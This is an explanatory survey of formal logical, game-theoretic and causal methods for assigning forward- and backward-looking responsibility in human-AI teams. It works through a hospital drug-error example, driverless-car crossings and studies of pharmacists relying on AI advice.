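# Formal Methods for Assigning Responsibility in Human-AI Teams, Before and After the Event

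## What responsibility means before and after an outcome

Formal methods for assigning responsibility use techniques from logic, game theory and the study of causation to define exactly what statements such as "the pharmacist is responsible for the overdose" mean. A computer can then check whether such a statement holds in a given description of events. Researchers developed many of these methods for multiagent systems, in which several decision-makers act in one environment. They also apply to teams of people and AI systems, because they require only a description of what each member can do, what each can observe and what follows from their joint actions.

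In a hospital ward, an AI system recommends a dose, a pharmacist checks the recommendation and a nurse gives the drug. The ward's managers must decide beforehand who is to ensure that no patient is harmed. If a patient is harmed, an investigator must decide who answers for it. Both are questions about responsibility. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "What is a person responsible for?" can be about past fault or present duties, and the answers can differ. For example, a patient might die after a porter with no duty in the matter swapped two bags, even though the pharmacist, whose duty was to check doses, had done so faultlessly that day.

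### The senses of the word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the standard classification of responsibility in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using a story about a drunken sea captain that Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew because his post carried that duty, which is role-responsibility. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he was a cause of it. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane and had the capacity to understand and control what he was doing. He is also legally and morally responsible for the deaths, which Hart calls liability-responsibility. The captain himself held the winter storms responsible, which is a correct use of the word because anything can be a cause.

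Hart used "role" in a broad sense. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, Hart says each has a role-responsibility. Teams that assign tasks by the hour need this broader sense.

In 2011 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel divided the senses of responsibility into forward-looking and backward-looking ones. A has forward-looking responsibility for X when A owes it to someone to see to it that X. A has backward-looking responsibility for X when it is fitting for someone to hold A responsible for X. Among the backward-looking senses, van de Poel also distinguished blameworthiness from liability and from accountability, the duty to answer for what happened. A person can be accountable without being blameworthy if they have a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

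| Sense | Direction | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Role or task | Forward | The pharmacist's job includes checking doses |
| Capacity | Neither; a precondition for blame | The nurse can understand and weigh reasons |
| Cause | Back | The AI system's recommendation contributed to the overdose |
| Accountability | Back | The pharmacist has to explain why the dose went through |
| Blameworthiness | Back | The pharmacist knew the dose was wrong and has no excuse |
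| Liability | Back | The hospital pays damages |

On van de Poel's account, someone who had a duty before an event can become accountable after it in two ways, which require different amounts of causal evidence. If a chief pharmacist has a duty to see to it that no dosing errors occur, neglects it, and an error occurs, the pharmacist is accountable even if nobody shows that the neglect caused that error. A nurse who breached some other duty, such as making a log entry, is accountable for the error only if the breach caused it. The chief pharmacist can delegate some of the supervision but still has a duty to supervise how it is done, presumably even when the delegate is software.

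Some object that all this puts too much weight on blame. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats responsibility as fundamentally the ability to answer for oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse, whether or not it is a good one. People who ask "why did you do that?" often want to understand. This account is hard to apply to AI systems. A language model will readily produce a paragraph explaining its recommendation, but the paragraph may not give the reasons on which the system acted.

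### From a word to a truth condition

Making any of these senses exact requires a model of the team and some vocabulary. An *agent* is any member of the team, human or artificial, that can choose between actions in the model; the word implies no moral standing. A *coalition* is a set of agents considered as acting together. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes what an agent or coalition does in each situation it can distinguish. The *outcome* is the property at issue, such as "the patient is never harmed". A *play* is one complete course of events, from the first recommendation to the patient's recovery or injury.

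A formal semantics then supplies a condition under which the sentence "agent *i* is responsible for this outcome" is true in a model. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, do this for two driverless cars, red and blue, at a crossing. Each can go forward or stop. If both go at once they crash; if they take turns, both get across. In their simplest version, which ignores what the cars know, the conditions come to this:

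- In prospect, a coalition is responsible for an outcome if it has a strategy that brings the outcome about whatever the other agents do.
- In retrospect, a coalition is responsible for an outcome that has occurred if it earlier had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, whatever the other agents did.

Neither car can ensure that both cross safely, because neither controls when the other moves. They can ensure it together, so the pair is prospectively responsible for safe passage. If they crash, each car is individually responsible in retrospect, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping.

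This is partly due to the choice of outcome. If the designer had required only that no crash ever occur, either car could have guaranteed that alone by never moving. Similarly, a ward has no overdoses if the nurse never gives any drugs.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues build stricter notions by adding conditions to bare power. Blameworthiness adds knowledge. Accountability adds to this that the agent had the outcome as an allocated task and failed to deliver it. Sanctionability takes power and knowledge and adds a norm that the agent broke, with a known penalty. ("Blameworthy" is generous here: nothing in power plus knowledge requires that the outcome was bad, or that anyone intended it.)

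On one reading of the knowledge condition, ignorance of the danger excuses an agent, while on another it does not excuse an agent that had an option it could recognise as safe. At one point they suggest the first reading, saying that red might misjudge blue's speed, fail to realise that going forward means a crash, and so be responsible without being blameworthy. Their worked model follows the second. Each car has a blind spot, since it cannot tell whether the other has already crossed, but both are blameworthy because each could have stopped in every situation that looked the same to it, and stopping would have avoided the crash. A nurse who does not know that the dose is wrong, but knows that withholding it and telephoning the pharmacist is always harmless, is blameless on the first reading but not on the second.

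### What a mixed team changes

These problems also arise in all-human teams, whose members share tasks and misjudge each other's speed. Responsibility is harder to assign in human-AI teams for reasons related to control, knowledge and blame.

Control in a human-AI team often changes hands within one task. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, describe surgeons who work alongside semi-autonomous robots, which act alone for parts of the operation and under human direction for others. If the operation fails, assigning responsibility requires looking at the whole sequence of events, not just at who was in control at the end, because an act that is safe when someone performs it can still steer the team towards a later state from which failure is inevitable.

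Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that people cannot always understand what they should take over, or when. This is a problem for the proposal that a human should always remain in control of the decisions that matter, and therefore responsible for them. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) address this kind of concern with criteria for a fair role: its description should be clear, it should suit the context, the person should be able to perform it with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly fails the third criterion, as would requiring the pharmacist to verify every recommendation if they arrive faster than anyone can read them.

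Agents may also differ in what they know. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) returns to the crossing and adds a pedestrian, Alice, whom a building hides from the blue car but not from the red one. If the red car warns the blue car and both still drive on, both are responsible for the injury. If the red car gives no warning and the blue car hits Alice, the blue car is not solely responsible, because it had no strategy for avoiding her given what it knew. The two cars could have prevented the accident as a group, since the red car could have warned the blue one. *Responsibility of AI Systems* adds that ignorance is a weaker excuse for a car that could have requested the information. On a ward, the AI system may have laboratory results that the nurse never sees, and the nurse may see a rash that nobody has entered in the record. A model therefore has to include sending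 a message as a possible action.

Some members of the team may not be appropriate targets of blame. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but hold that it cannot bear moral or legal duties, moral responsibility or legal liability, because it is not a voluntary actor and cannot choose not to act as it does. Institutions can bear all of these, on their view, because they consist of people who can choose. *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) is less strict. It finds it reasonable that every agent with a degree of autonomy takes a degree of blameworthiness, although it agrees that punishment as retribution is meaningless for a machine. Much of the disagreement disappears if "blameworthy" in a formula means only that the agent met the formula's conditions, but it returns if someone treats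 the formula's result as a reason to blame the software instead of the hospital.

People's intuitive judgements tend to go the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of 1,801 people read about a bank's loan team that had made a mistake, without being told which member was at fault. In most versions the mistake was seriously harmful, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when participants had to imagine being the human member. The data are consistent with the explanation that people see the AI as having less autonomy. The cases were imagined and the researchers did not preregister the studies, but the effect appeared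 in all four.

This is not necessarily a bias, because someone who agrees with Porter and colleagues that an AI system cannot be morally responsible has to place the responsibility elsewhere. But that reasoning gives no grounds for choosing the human teammate over the vendor, or over the manager who paired the human with the AI system. A method that makes each step explicit at least shows where that choice was made.

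### A research programme for both directions

In 2021 and 2022, Yazdanpanah and colleagues aimed to join prospective and retrospective responsibility in one agenda. Prospective responsibility serves reliability, which means that the system does what society needs and copes when a part fails. Retrospective responsibility serves legality by making it possible to say, after something has gone wrong, who broke which rule and who should bear the consequences.

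For reliability, the 2022 paper proposes using degrees of responsibility to measure resilience. Suppose only agent A, in a system of three software agents, can update some value. If A fails, nobody can correct the problem. If a second agent has the same responsibility, the system loses some efficiency but survives A's failure. Similarly, tasks should go to agents that can deliver them and will have to account for it if they don't.

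That redundancy makes responsibility harder to assign after the event. If two pharmacists could each have caught an error and both missed it, each had the power to prevent the harm, which raises a question about how to divide responsibility that wouldn't arise with a single checker. Yazdanpanah and colleagues worry about a harder case, which they call a responsibility void. One enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. The traveller would have died even if either enemy had done nothing, so neither is responsible under a test that requires an individual's act to have made the difference. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use "void" broadly, for any case where a group is responsible and the members' shares are unclear. In a narrower use, a void is an outcome for which a formal rule assigns no individual any responsibility.

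The legality side also includes liability. The authors argue that when the owner of a driverless car gave it no direct instructions, a court can no longer simply treat the owner as having acted through the car. They want automated tools to support judges, not replace them, and they hope a formal account will show what a system must record for an investigator to reason about responsibility later. They also call for agents that weigh their own prospective responsibility when choosing actions, methods for handling conflicting norms (a car carrying a passenger who urgently needs a hospital must either speed or arrive late), and ways to combine learned norms with logical reasoning under uncertainty.

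These are position papers, so they offer arguments and open problems rather than results. The pairing of forward-looking responsibility with reliability and backward-looking responsibility with legality is also only approximate. The law imposes many duties before an outcome occurs. Porter and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act, which requires producers of high-risk systems to assess conformity before deployment. Safety engineers, meanwhile, trace the causes of past accidents mainly to prevent future ones.

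### Where the moral premises come in

Dastani and Yazdanpanah divide most of the formal accounts into two families. Event-oriented accounts use a causal model to identify events without which the outcome would not have occurred. Agent-oriented accounts start from what individuals and groups could have ensured or avoided. Both describe causes and powers, but a moral verdict also requires premises that neither family supplies.

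The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees give three conditions for holding an agent responsible for an outcome. First, the agent's action must be causally related to the outcome. Second, the agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Third, the agent must be a moral agent, meaning that it is autonomous, acts intentionally and can tell right from wrong. Causal models address the first condition and strategic models address the second, though deciding what counts as "reasonable" is already a value judgement. Researchers usually assume, rather than model, which agents meet the third. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) found that agent-oriented work had begun to represent what agents know, but that their motives and the norms that apply to them still needed work. They also ask whether swerving off the road remains a real alternative for a car if its manufacturer designed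 it never to sacrifice its passengers. They leave that question open and would have courts make the final assignment of responsibility in practice.

In everyday cases too, a person may not be to blame for an outcome they caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical AI, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as an employer may be for an employee.

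In a harder case at the crossing, Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine that a green car hits Alice, and that a blue car would have hit her if the green one had not got there first. Breaking the norm against hitting pedestrians carries a fine of $100,000, and they conclude that the two cars are sanctionable as a group because together they could have prevented the collision. Someone who thinks fines exist to deter will probably accept that the blue car's owner should pay a share even though that car hit nobody, but someone who thinks fines exist to repay a wrong done to Alice probably will not.

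## Modelling the team and the outcome

Every formal verdict about responsibility depends on a model of the team and the outcome. Whoever builds the model decides which parties to include, what each can do and observe, what is left to chance, and which outcome is at issue. Any of these choices can change who is found responsible, even if the definition of responsibility stays the same.

### The drug-error example

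The following hospital example is invented, and it leaves out most of what happens on a ward so that readers can check the results by hand.

An AI system proposes either a safe drug or an unsafe one. A pharmacist, who can see which it is, flags the proposal or lets it through. The nurse always gives an unflagged drug. If there is a flag, the nurse either heeds it and withholds the drug, or ignores it and gives the drug anyway. The patient comes to harm if the nurse gives an unsafe drug, and not otherwise. As a tree, with the AI system's choice at the root:

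- The AI system proposes the safe drug.
  - The pharmacist lets it through and the nurse gives it: no harm.
  - The pharmacist flags it.
    - The nurse heeds the flag: no harm, but no treatment either.
    - The nurse ignores the flag: no harm.
- The AI system proposes the unsafe drug.
  - The pharmacist lets it through and the nurse gives it: harm.
  - The pharmacist flags it.
    - The nurse heeds the flag: no harm.
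    - The nurse ignores the flag: harm.

The tree has six plays, and two of them end in harm.

The least realistic assumption is that the nurse cannot refuse an unflagged drug. This keeps the tree small, but once the pharmacist lets a drug through, the nurse has no decision to make and so cannot prevent anything.

In a variant, there are two drugs, A and B, and two kinds of patient. Drug A harms the first kind and drug B harms the second. Chance determines the patient's kind, which only the pharmacist can see. The AI system proposes a drug without knowing the patient's kind, and the pharmacist and the nurse then have the same choices as before. This tree has twelve plays, four of which end in harm.

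### Who counts as an agent

The model must also define what counts as "the AI system". Dastani and Yazdanpanah treat the software that controls a driverless car as the agent, not the car with its engine and brakes, because the software can decide to brake even when the brakes are broken. Similarly, if an infusion pump jams on the ward, the jam is a chance event in the AI system's environment, not one of its actions.

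Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, model a car that a human driver and a driving assistant control together, with help from an obstacle detector. They treat all three as agents, including the detector, which only signals or fails to signal. Whether the driver is paying attention is part of the environment. In this model the driver can therefore be responsible for not braking but not for being distracted. (A court would probably want to hear about the driver's phone.)

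The drug-error tree does not include the developer. Suppose the developer could have tested the AI system before release, and that testing would have removed all its unsafe proposals. A new choice at the root represents this. "Test" leads to a tree in which the AI system can propose only the safe drug, and "skip" leads to the tree above. The developer now has a sure way to prevent both harmful plays. If the model's builder removes that choice, nothing changes on the ward, but the developer can't be found responsible in any later verdict, because the formal rules assign responsibility only to agents in the model and the coalitions they can form.

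We can identify something as a cause only if the model has a variable for it. As Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), nobody can conclude that smoking caused Sam's lung cancer from a model that has no variable for smoking.

The results do not show when an agent is missing from the model. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, divide responsibility into shares. If a harm has occurred that the agents in the model could together have prevented, the shares add up to one. If the model leaves out the developer, they still add up to one, but all the responsibility is divided among the AI system, the pharmacist and the nurse. Baier and colleagues do not intend their shares for comparison between models, and the effect of leaving out an agent is a good reason not to compare them.

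In the same way, a model could leave out a hospital that set the staffing levels. On the view that institutions can bear moral responsibility and AI systems cannot, a model that includes the AI system but not the hospital includes the wrong one.

A modeller cannot include everyone, though. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, imagine asking what caused a serious traffic accident. An engineer blames the road design, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and a model with suitable variables can accommodate it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes causal judgements partly subjective, but they expect modellers to defend their choices, as a lawyer would have to in court.

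One of their tests is whether the verdict stays stable as the builder adds variables one at a time. If it keeps flipping, an opponent has good grounds to reject any single model in the sequence, but if it settles, the builder has a strong reason to stop adding variables. On the ward, the builder might add the developer, then the hospital, then the regulator, and check each time whether the verdict on the pharmacist changes.

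*Causes and Explanations*, an early statement of the structural approach to causation, holds that the choice of variables also depends partly on what the model is for. A ward manager who can change only the ward's own procedures might reasonably leave out the developer, but a court deciding who pays could not. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) also raises the question of who is allowed to create the model. If the AI system's vendor supplies a model that omits the vendor, someone should ask why it was left out.

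### What each agent can do and see

An agent's power in a model depends on the actions the model's builder gives it. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who obey the highest-ranking officer when orders conflict. A sergeant and a major both order them to march. If "march" is the only possible order in the model, the model cannot represent that the major would have prevailed if the two had disagreed, so each officer needs at least one other possible order. A model of a hospital ward has the same gap if a doctor and an AI system can each only recommend giving a drug.

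Game theorists model what agents can see with *information sets*. An information set is a group of states that an agent cannot tell apart when it has to act, so the agent's strategy must prescribe the same behaviour in all of them.

In the basic example, the nurse sees a flag but not the reason for it, so the states after a flagged safe drug and a flagged unsafe drug form one information set. The nurse can choose to heed flags or ignore them, but cannot choose to heed only the justified ones. In the variant, the AI system cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart. It therefore has no strategy "propose whichever drug is harmless", because that would require different proposals in two states that look identical to it.

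A group can know more than its members do. In the games of Baier and colleagues, a group can tell two states apart if any member's earlier observations or actions differ between them. In the variant, the pharmacist and the nurse, as a group, therefore know the patient's kind by the time the nurse acts. The AI system and the pharmacist, as a group, do not know it when the AI system makes its proposal, because the pharmacist's turn comes later. If the pharmacist could have briefed the AI system beforehand, the builder has to either add the briefing as an earlier step or use a model that specifies what every agent knows at every moment and pools that knowledge. With pooled knowledge, the pair could pick the harmless drug. These differences between models are easy to overlook because the same English description fits all of them.

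Baier and colleagues also assume *perfect recall*, meaning that agents never forget what they have seen and done. They consider this reasonable for short episodes. It fits a case involving one drug and one patient better than the last hour of a night shift, when staff may have forgotten earlier details.

### Chance

A game tree represents chance as an extra player, usually called Nature, which has no aims and picks each branch with a fixed probability. In the variant, Nature chooses the kind of patient.

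Chance can also affect the outcome after the agents have acted. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two autonomous vehicles approaching a junction in snow. If neither brakes, they crash. A vehicle that brakes may still slide on, with probability 0.2 for the first vehicle and 0.6 for the second. If both brake, the probability of a crash is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

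How much these numbers matter depends on the definition of responsibility. If responsibility depends on whether a group could have *guaranteed* that no harm would occur, a risk of one in a million rules out that guarantee just as a risk of one in two does. No group of vehicles that has to cross in the snow can guarantee safety. If responsibility depends on how far an agent raised or lowered the probability of harm, the size of each risk matters and someone must have measured it.

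### Writing down the outcome

*Temporal logic* is a language for properties of whole sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "at every moment", F for "at some moment" and U for "until". The symbol ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if ... then". Some outcomes on the ward are:

- G ¬harm: no harm ever occurs.
- F treated: the patient gets treatment at some point.
- G (flag → F review): every flag eventually leads to a review.
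- ¬given U checked: a check takes place, and nobody gives the drug before it.

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), call properties like the first three safety, reachability and response. The differences matter when dividing up duties. A car that never moves is safe because it avoids every crash, but it fails reachability because it never gets anyone across. Similarly, if the nurse heeds a flag on a safe drug, the play satisfies the safety property but fails the reachability one.

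The model's builder must also decide when a play ends. If plays can go on forever, no finite delay falsifies "eventually", so a ward required to treat a patient "eventually" could keep postponing the treatment without breaking the rule at any particular moment. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a temporal logic for finite sequences, since its robots have to finish their tasks. Mu and Najib give each outcome a time limit, such as a crash within the next step. But a limit can exclude later harm. If the model stops on day three and the patient reacts to the drug on day ten, G ¬harm is still true in the model.

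### Five kinds of model

Most formal work on responsibility uses one of five kinds of model.

| Model | What the builder specifies | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Transition system | States and the possible steps between them | Finding out whether harm can happen at all |
| Concurrent game | Each agent's actions in each state, and the next state for every combination of actions | Finding out what a group can ensure when agents act at the same time |
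| Extensive-form game | A tree of turns, with information sets and moves by Nature | Tracking who knew what, and when |
| Concurrent stochastic game | A concurrent game in which a combination of actions leads to several states with given probabilities | Finding out how likely harm is, and how far a group can reduce the risk |
| Structural causal model | Variables, with an equation for each one that the model explains | Finding out what would have happened if one thing had been different |

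The textbook chapter *Alternating-Time Temporal Logics* (2016) explains that transition systems treat transitions as primitive, without regard to what produces them. A transition system for the ward therefore shows that harm is possible and avoidable, but not who could avoid it.

Concurrent games also specify which agent takes each action. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced a logic for these games in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*. Older temporal logics could express claims about all paths or some path, and theirs can also express claims about the paths that remain possible when certain players follow a strategy. A concurrent game can model turn-taking by giving every agent except the one whose turn it is a single "do nothing" action. In the basic version, strategies depend on the full sequence of states so far, so every agent sees the whole sequence unless the modeller limits which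 states each agent can tell apart.

Extensive-form games have those limits built in, but they get large because every history needs its own branch. A finite tree suits a single drug error, but a concurrent game works better for a ward that repeats the same routine indefinitely, because the game can return to earlier states.

A structural causal model looks quite different, because it has no moves. It divides variables into *exogenous* ones, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* ones, whose values follow from the equations. For the drug error, let A be 1 if the AI system proposes the unsafe drug, P be 1 if the pharmacist flags it and N be 1 if the nurse heeds flags. Let D be 1 if the nurse gives the drug and H be 1 if the patient comes to harm. Then:

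- D = 1 − min(P, N), so the nurse gives the drug unless there is a flag and the nurse heeds flags.
- H = min(A, D), so harm requires both an unsafe drug and a nurse who gives it.

An equation also describes the pharmacist's behaviour. P = A describes a pharmacist who flags exactly the unsafe drugs, and P = 0 describes one who lets everything through. To find what would have happened if the pharmacist had flagged the drug, we replace the equation for P with P = 1, keep the others and solve again. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, in that setting P changes D but setting D does not change P.

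If N represents what the nurse *would* have done, it has a value even on a play with no flag. The play doesn't contain that information, so a causal model of a real incident needs evidence about a decision the nurse never made.

Researchers can translate causal models into games. Baier and colleagues turn every endogenous variable into a player, so in the drug example "harm" would get a move, and they let every player see all earlier moves. Kerkhove and colleagues give moves only to variables that the builder has marked as agents, and the equations determine the rest. The second translation seems better suited to mixed teams because it distinguishes people and software from events, but it depends on the builder marking the right variables.

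### Three ways to represent a person

After deciding that the pharmacist and the nurse are agents, the model's builder still has to decide how they behave. The builder can leave a person free to choose, give them a fixed strategy, or have them act with given probabilities.

A model that lets people choose any of their options needs only a list of those options, not data about people's habits, but any guarantee must then hold whatever they do. For example, a group that wants to guarantee it can prevent harm by flagging has to include the nurse, who might otherwise ignore the flags. Muvvala and colleagues, who study robots that move blocks next to a person, argue that this approach treats the person as an adversary and makes the robot too pessimistic. Earlier researchers softened the assumption by capping the number of times the person could interfere. If the cap is 30, the robot acts after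 the thirtieth interference as though there will be no more, even though thirty interferences are, if anything, a reason to expect another.

A fixed strategy is a rule such as "the nurse heeds every flag". The others can rely on this rule, which makes it easier for them to ensure a good outcome. The rule also affects verdicts after the event. If the pharmacist let an unsafe drug through, whether a flag would have saved the patient depends on whether the nurse would have heeded it. The builder could take the rule from a written protocol, but staff may not follow the protocol. Records of past cases show what staff did, but as Hajnorouzi and colleagues point out, they may lack the rare actions that matter most for safety.

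Hajnorouzi and colleagues take a middle course between letting the modelled human act freely and making them follow a fixed rule. They start with a computer simulation of human perception, thought and action, which in their case study represents a driver. A learning algorithm repeatedly queries the simulation and builds a small finite-state model of its behaviour. Another program then looks for a strategy that keeps the automation safe whatever the small model does. The guarantee holds only if real drivers behave like the small model. They propose testing the strategy against the full simulation and learning again from the failures, but did not apply that loop in their case study. The simulation also needs checking against people.

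A model in which people act with given probabilities requires measured frequencies, and a few exist for pharmacists. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared pictures of filled prescriptions with reference pictures. When the AI system approved the wrong drug, pharmacists still rejected it 76.7% of the time if the system gave plain advice, and 83.3% of the time if it also displayed its uncertainty. Someone building a model could use such a figure as the chance that the pharmacist flags an unsafe proposal.

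But each pharmacist saw only two such cases with AI advice, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 rejections out of 30. If the decisions were independent, 23 rejections would be compatible with a true rate from about 60% to nearly 90%. The researchers also lowered the system's accuracy from over 98% to 79% to get enough errors to study, which may have made the pharmacists warier than they would be at work.

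Figures for ignored warnings vary even more. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. If the pharmacist flags 76.7% of unsafe proposals, an unsafe proposal leads to harm about 26% of the time when the nurse ignores 4% of flags, and about 67% of the time when the nurse ignores 57%. These results are not forecasts, because the rates come from different tasks and different staff, but anyone who uses a single override rate in a model should state which ward it came from.

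The probabilities may also change over time. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, had 50 pharmacists rate their trust in a pill-recognition system after every check. When the system wrongly rejected a correct drug, trust fell about two points more on a 100-point scale if the system was challenging a decision the pharmacist had already made than if its advice had been visible from the start. If trust affects flagging, the chance of a flag depends on the system's earlier errors. Mu and Najib assume *memoryless* strategies, which attach the same probabilities to a state every time it occurs. To represent a pharmacist who has grown suspicious, the builder therefore has to include the AI system's recent errors in the state.

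Finally, the builder has to decide whether each probability belongs to an agent's strategy or to the environment. In Mu and Najib's junction, a vehicle that brakes only half the time is following a strategy and could have followed another, whereas the ice is a fixed feature of the world. A pharmacist who misses 23% of unsafe drugs could be modelled either way. If the misses are part of the pharmacist's strategy, a later rule can take into account what would have happened had the pharmacist been more careful. If they are fixed, like the ice, the pharmacist is no longer an agent and is left out of the verdicts, as the developer was. The frequencies are the same in both models, so data on missed errors can't settle which one is right.

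## Before the event: who can ensure a property and who should

Once a hospital has a model of its ward team, its managers can work out which members can keep the patient safe, and then decide which of those members should. The first step calls for a strategic logic, which describes what groups of agents can guarantee, and the second for a deontic logic, which describes obligations, prohibitions and permissions. A manager who uses only one may give a nurse a duty that no nurse could carry out, or rely on a pharmacist who could prevent an error but has not been told to.

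### What a coalition can guarantee

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues designed for concurrent games, is the usual language for describing what agents can ensure. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2016) explains that the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means coalition A has a collective strategy that guarantees the temporal property φ, whatever the other agents do.

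An ATL formula takes one of the forms p, ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), where p is a basic fact such as "harm", ∧ means "and" and X means "at the next moment". Let out(q, s) be the set of all plays that start in state q and on which the members of A follow their collective strategy s. Then, in state q:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true if, for some s, φ is true in the next state of every play in out(q, s).
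- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true if, for some s, φ is true in every state of every play in out(q, s).
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true if, for some s, every play in out(q, s) reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true in all the states before it.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ means that A can bring φ about sooner or later, and it abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). In each case the coalition commits to a strategy before anyone else acts, so the strategy must work against every response, however unlikely.

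On the drug-error tree, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬harm is true at the root because the AI system can propose the safe drug. ⟨⟨pharmacist⟩⟩G ¬harm is false because the nurse may ignore a flag. But the nested formula ⟨⟨pharmacist⟩⟩F ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩G ¬harm is true because the pharmacist can, by flagging, bring about a state in which the nurse can prevent harm alone.

A coalition may be unable to guarantee safety even when everyone else is unable to guarantee harm. In the variant with two kinds of patient, the AI system cannot guarantee safety, but the pharmacist and the nurse cannot guarantee harm either, because the drug may happen to suit the patient.

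### The smallest coalitions that can prevent harm

A coalition that can keep the patient safe can still do so after gaining a member, so such coalitions are common. Of the eight possible coalitions on the basic tree (including the empty one), five can. Baier and colleagues keep only those that need every member. They call a coalition C *forward responsible* for a bad outcome E if C has a strategy that avoids E on every play and no smaller coalition drawn from C has one. Being forward responsible for an overdose therefore means being able to prevent it. They also prove a theorem that connects forward responsibility with responsibility on a play that has already ended badly.

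Two coalitions on the ward meet the definition. The AI system can prevent harm alone by proposing the safe drug. The pharmacist and the nurse can prevent it together if the pharmacist flags an unsafe drug and the nurse heeds the flag, but neither can do it without the other.

In the variant, the pharmacist and the nurse are the only smallest coalition left, because the AI system cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart. The AI system and the pharmacist cannot ensure the property together, because the pharmacist acts after the AI system and the nurse may ignore a flag. The AI system and the nurse cannot ensure it either, because the pharmacist may let the drug through. If the hospital adds a step in which the pharmacist briefs the AI system before it proposes anything, the AI system and the pharmacist become another smallest coalition, and the pharmacist then belongs to both.

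Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, had already separated a weak and a strong version of this idea, both looking one step ahead. A coalition can *enforce* a set of states if its members have a joint action that leads into that set whatever the others do at the same moment. It is *weakly responsible* for a state of affairs if it can enforce the opposite and no smaller part of it can. It is *responsible* if it can enforce the opposite and every other coalition that can do so contains it, a condition that at most one coalition can meet.

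Looking only one step ahead is not enough for the ward example. Harm never follows directly from the AI system's proposal, so even the empty coalition avoids it for one step. The definitions work if each agent's whole strategy counts as a single action. The basic ward then has two weakly responsible coalitions and none that is responsible in the strong sense. In the variant, the pharmacist and the nurse are responsible in the strong sense.

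Bulling and Dastani also prove that there is a unique *most responsible* coalition, consisting of the agents who belong to every weakly responsible coalition. A safety engineer would call its members single points of failure. The coalition is empty in the basic ward. In the variant it contains the pharmacist and the nurse, and with the briefing step added it contains only the pharmacist.

### When members of the team know different things

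*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) allows for many steps and hidden information. It uses *uniform* strategies, in which an agent does the same thing in any two states it cannot tell apart. A coalition is forward responsible in state q for a set of bad states if it has a uniform strategy that keeps every play from q out of those states, and no smaller group within it has such a strategy.

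They illustrate this with four community leaders, N, E, W and S, who visit a king. N and E hold pills with 1 and 3 grams of a poison, while W and S hold 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. A gram of one neutralises a gram of the other, but a surplus of 4 grams of either kills. Each leader decides whether to drop a pill into the king's cup without knowing what the others do. Four smallest groups can keep the king alive:

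- N and S, if both keep their pills.
- E and S, if both keep theirs.
- W and S, if W drops a pill and S does not.
- N, E and W, if only E drops one.

N and W cannot do it as a pair, because the right choice for them depends on what E and S do.

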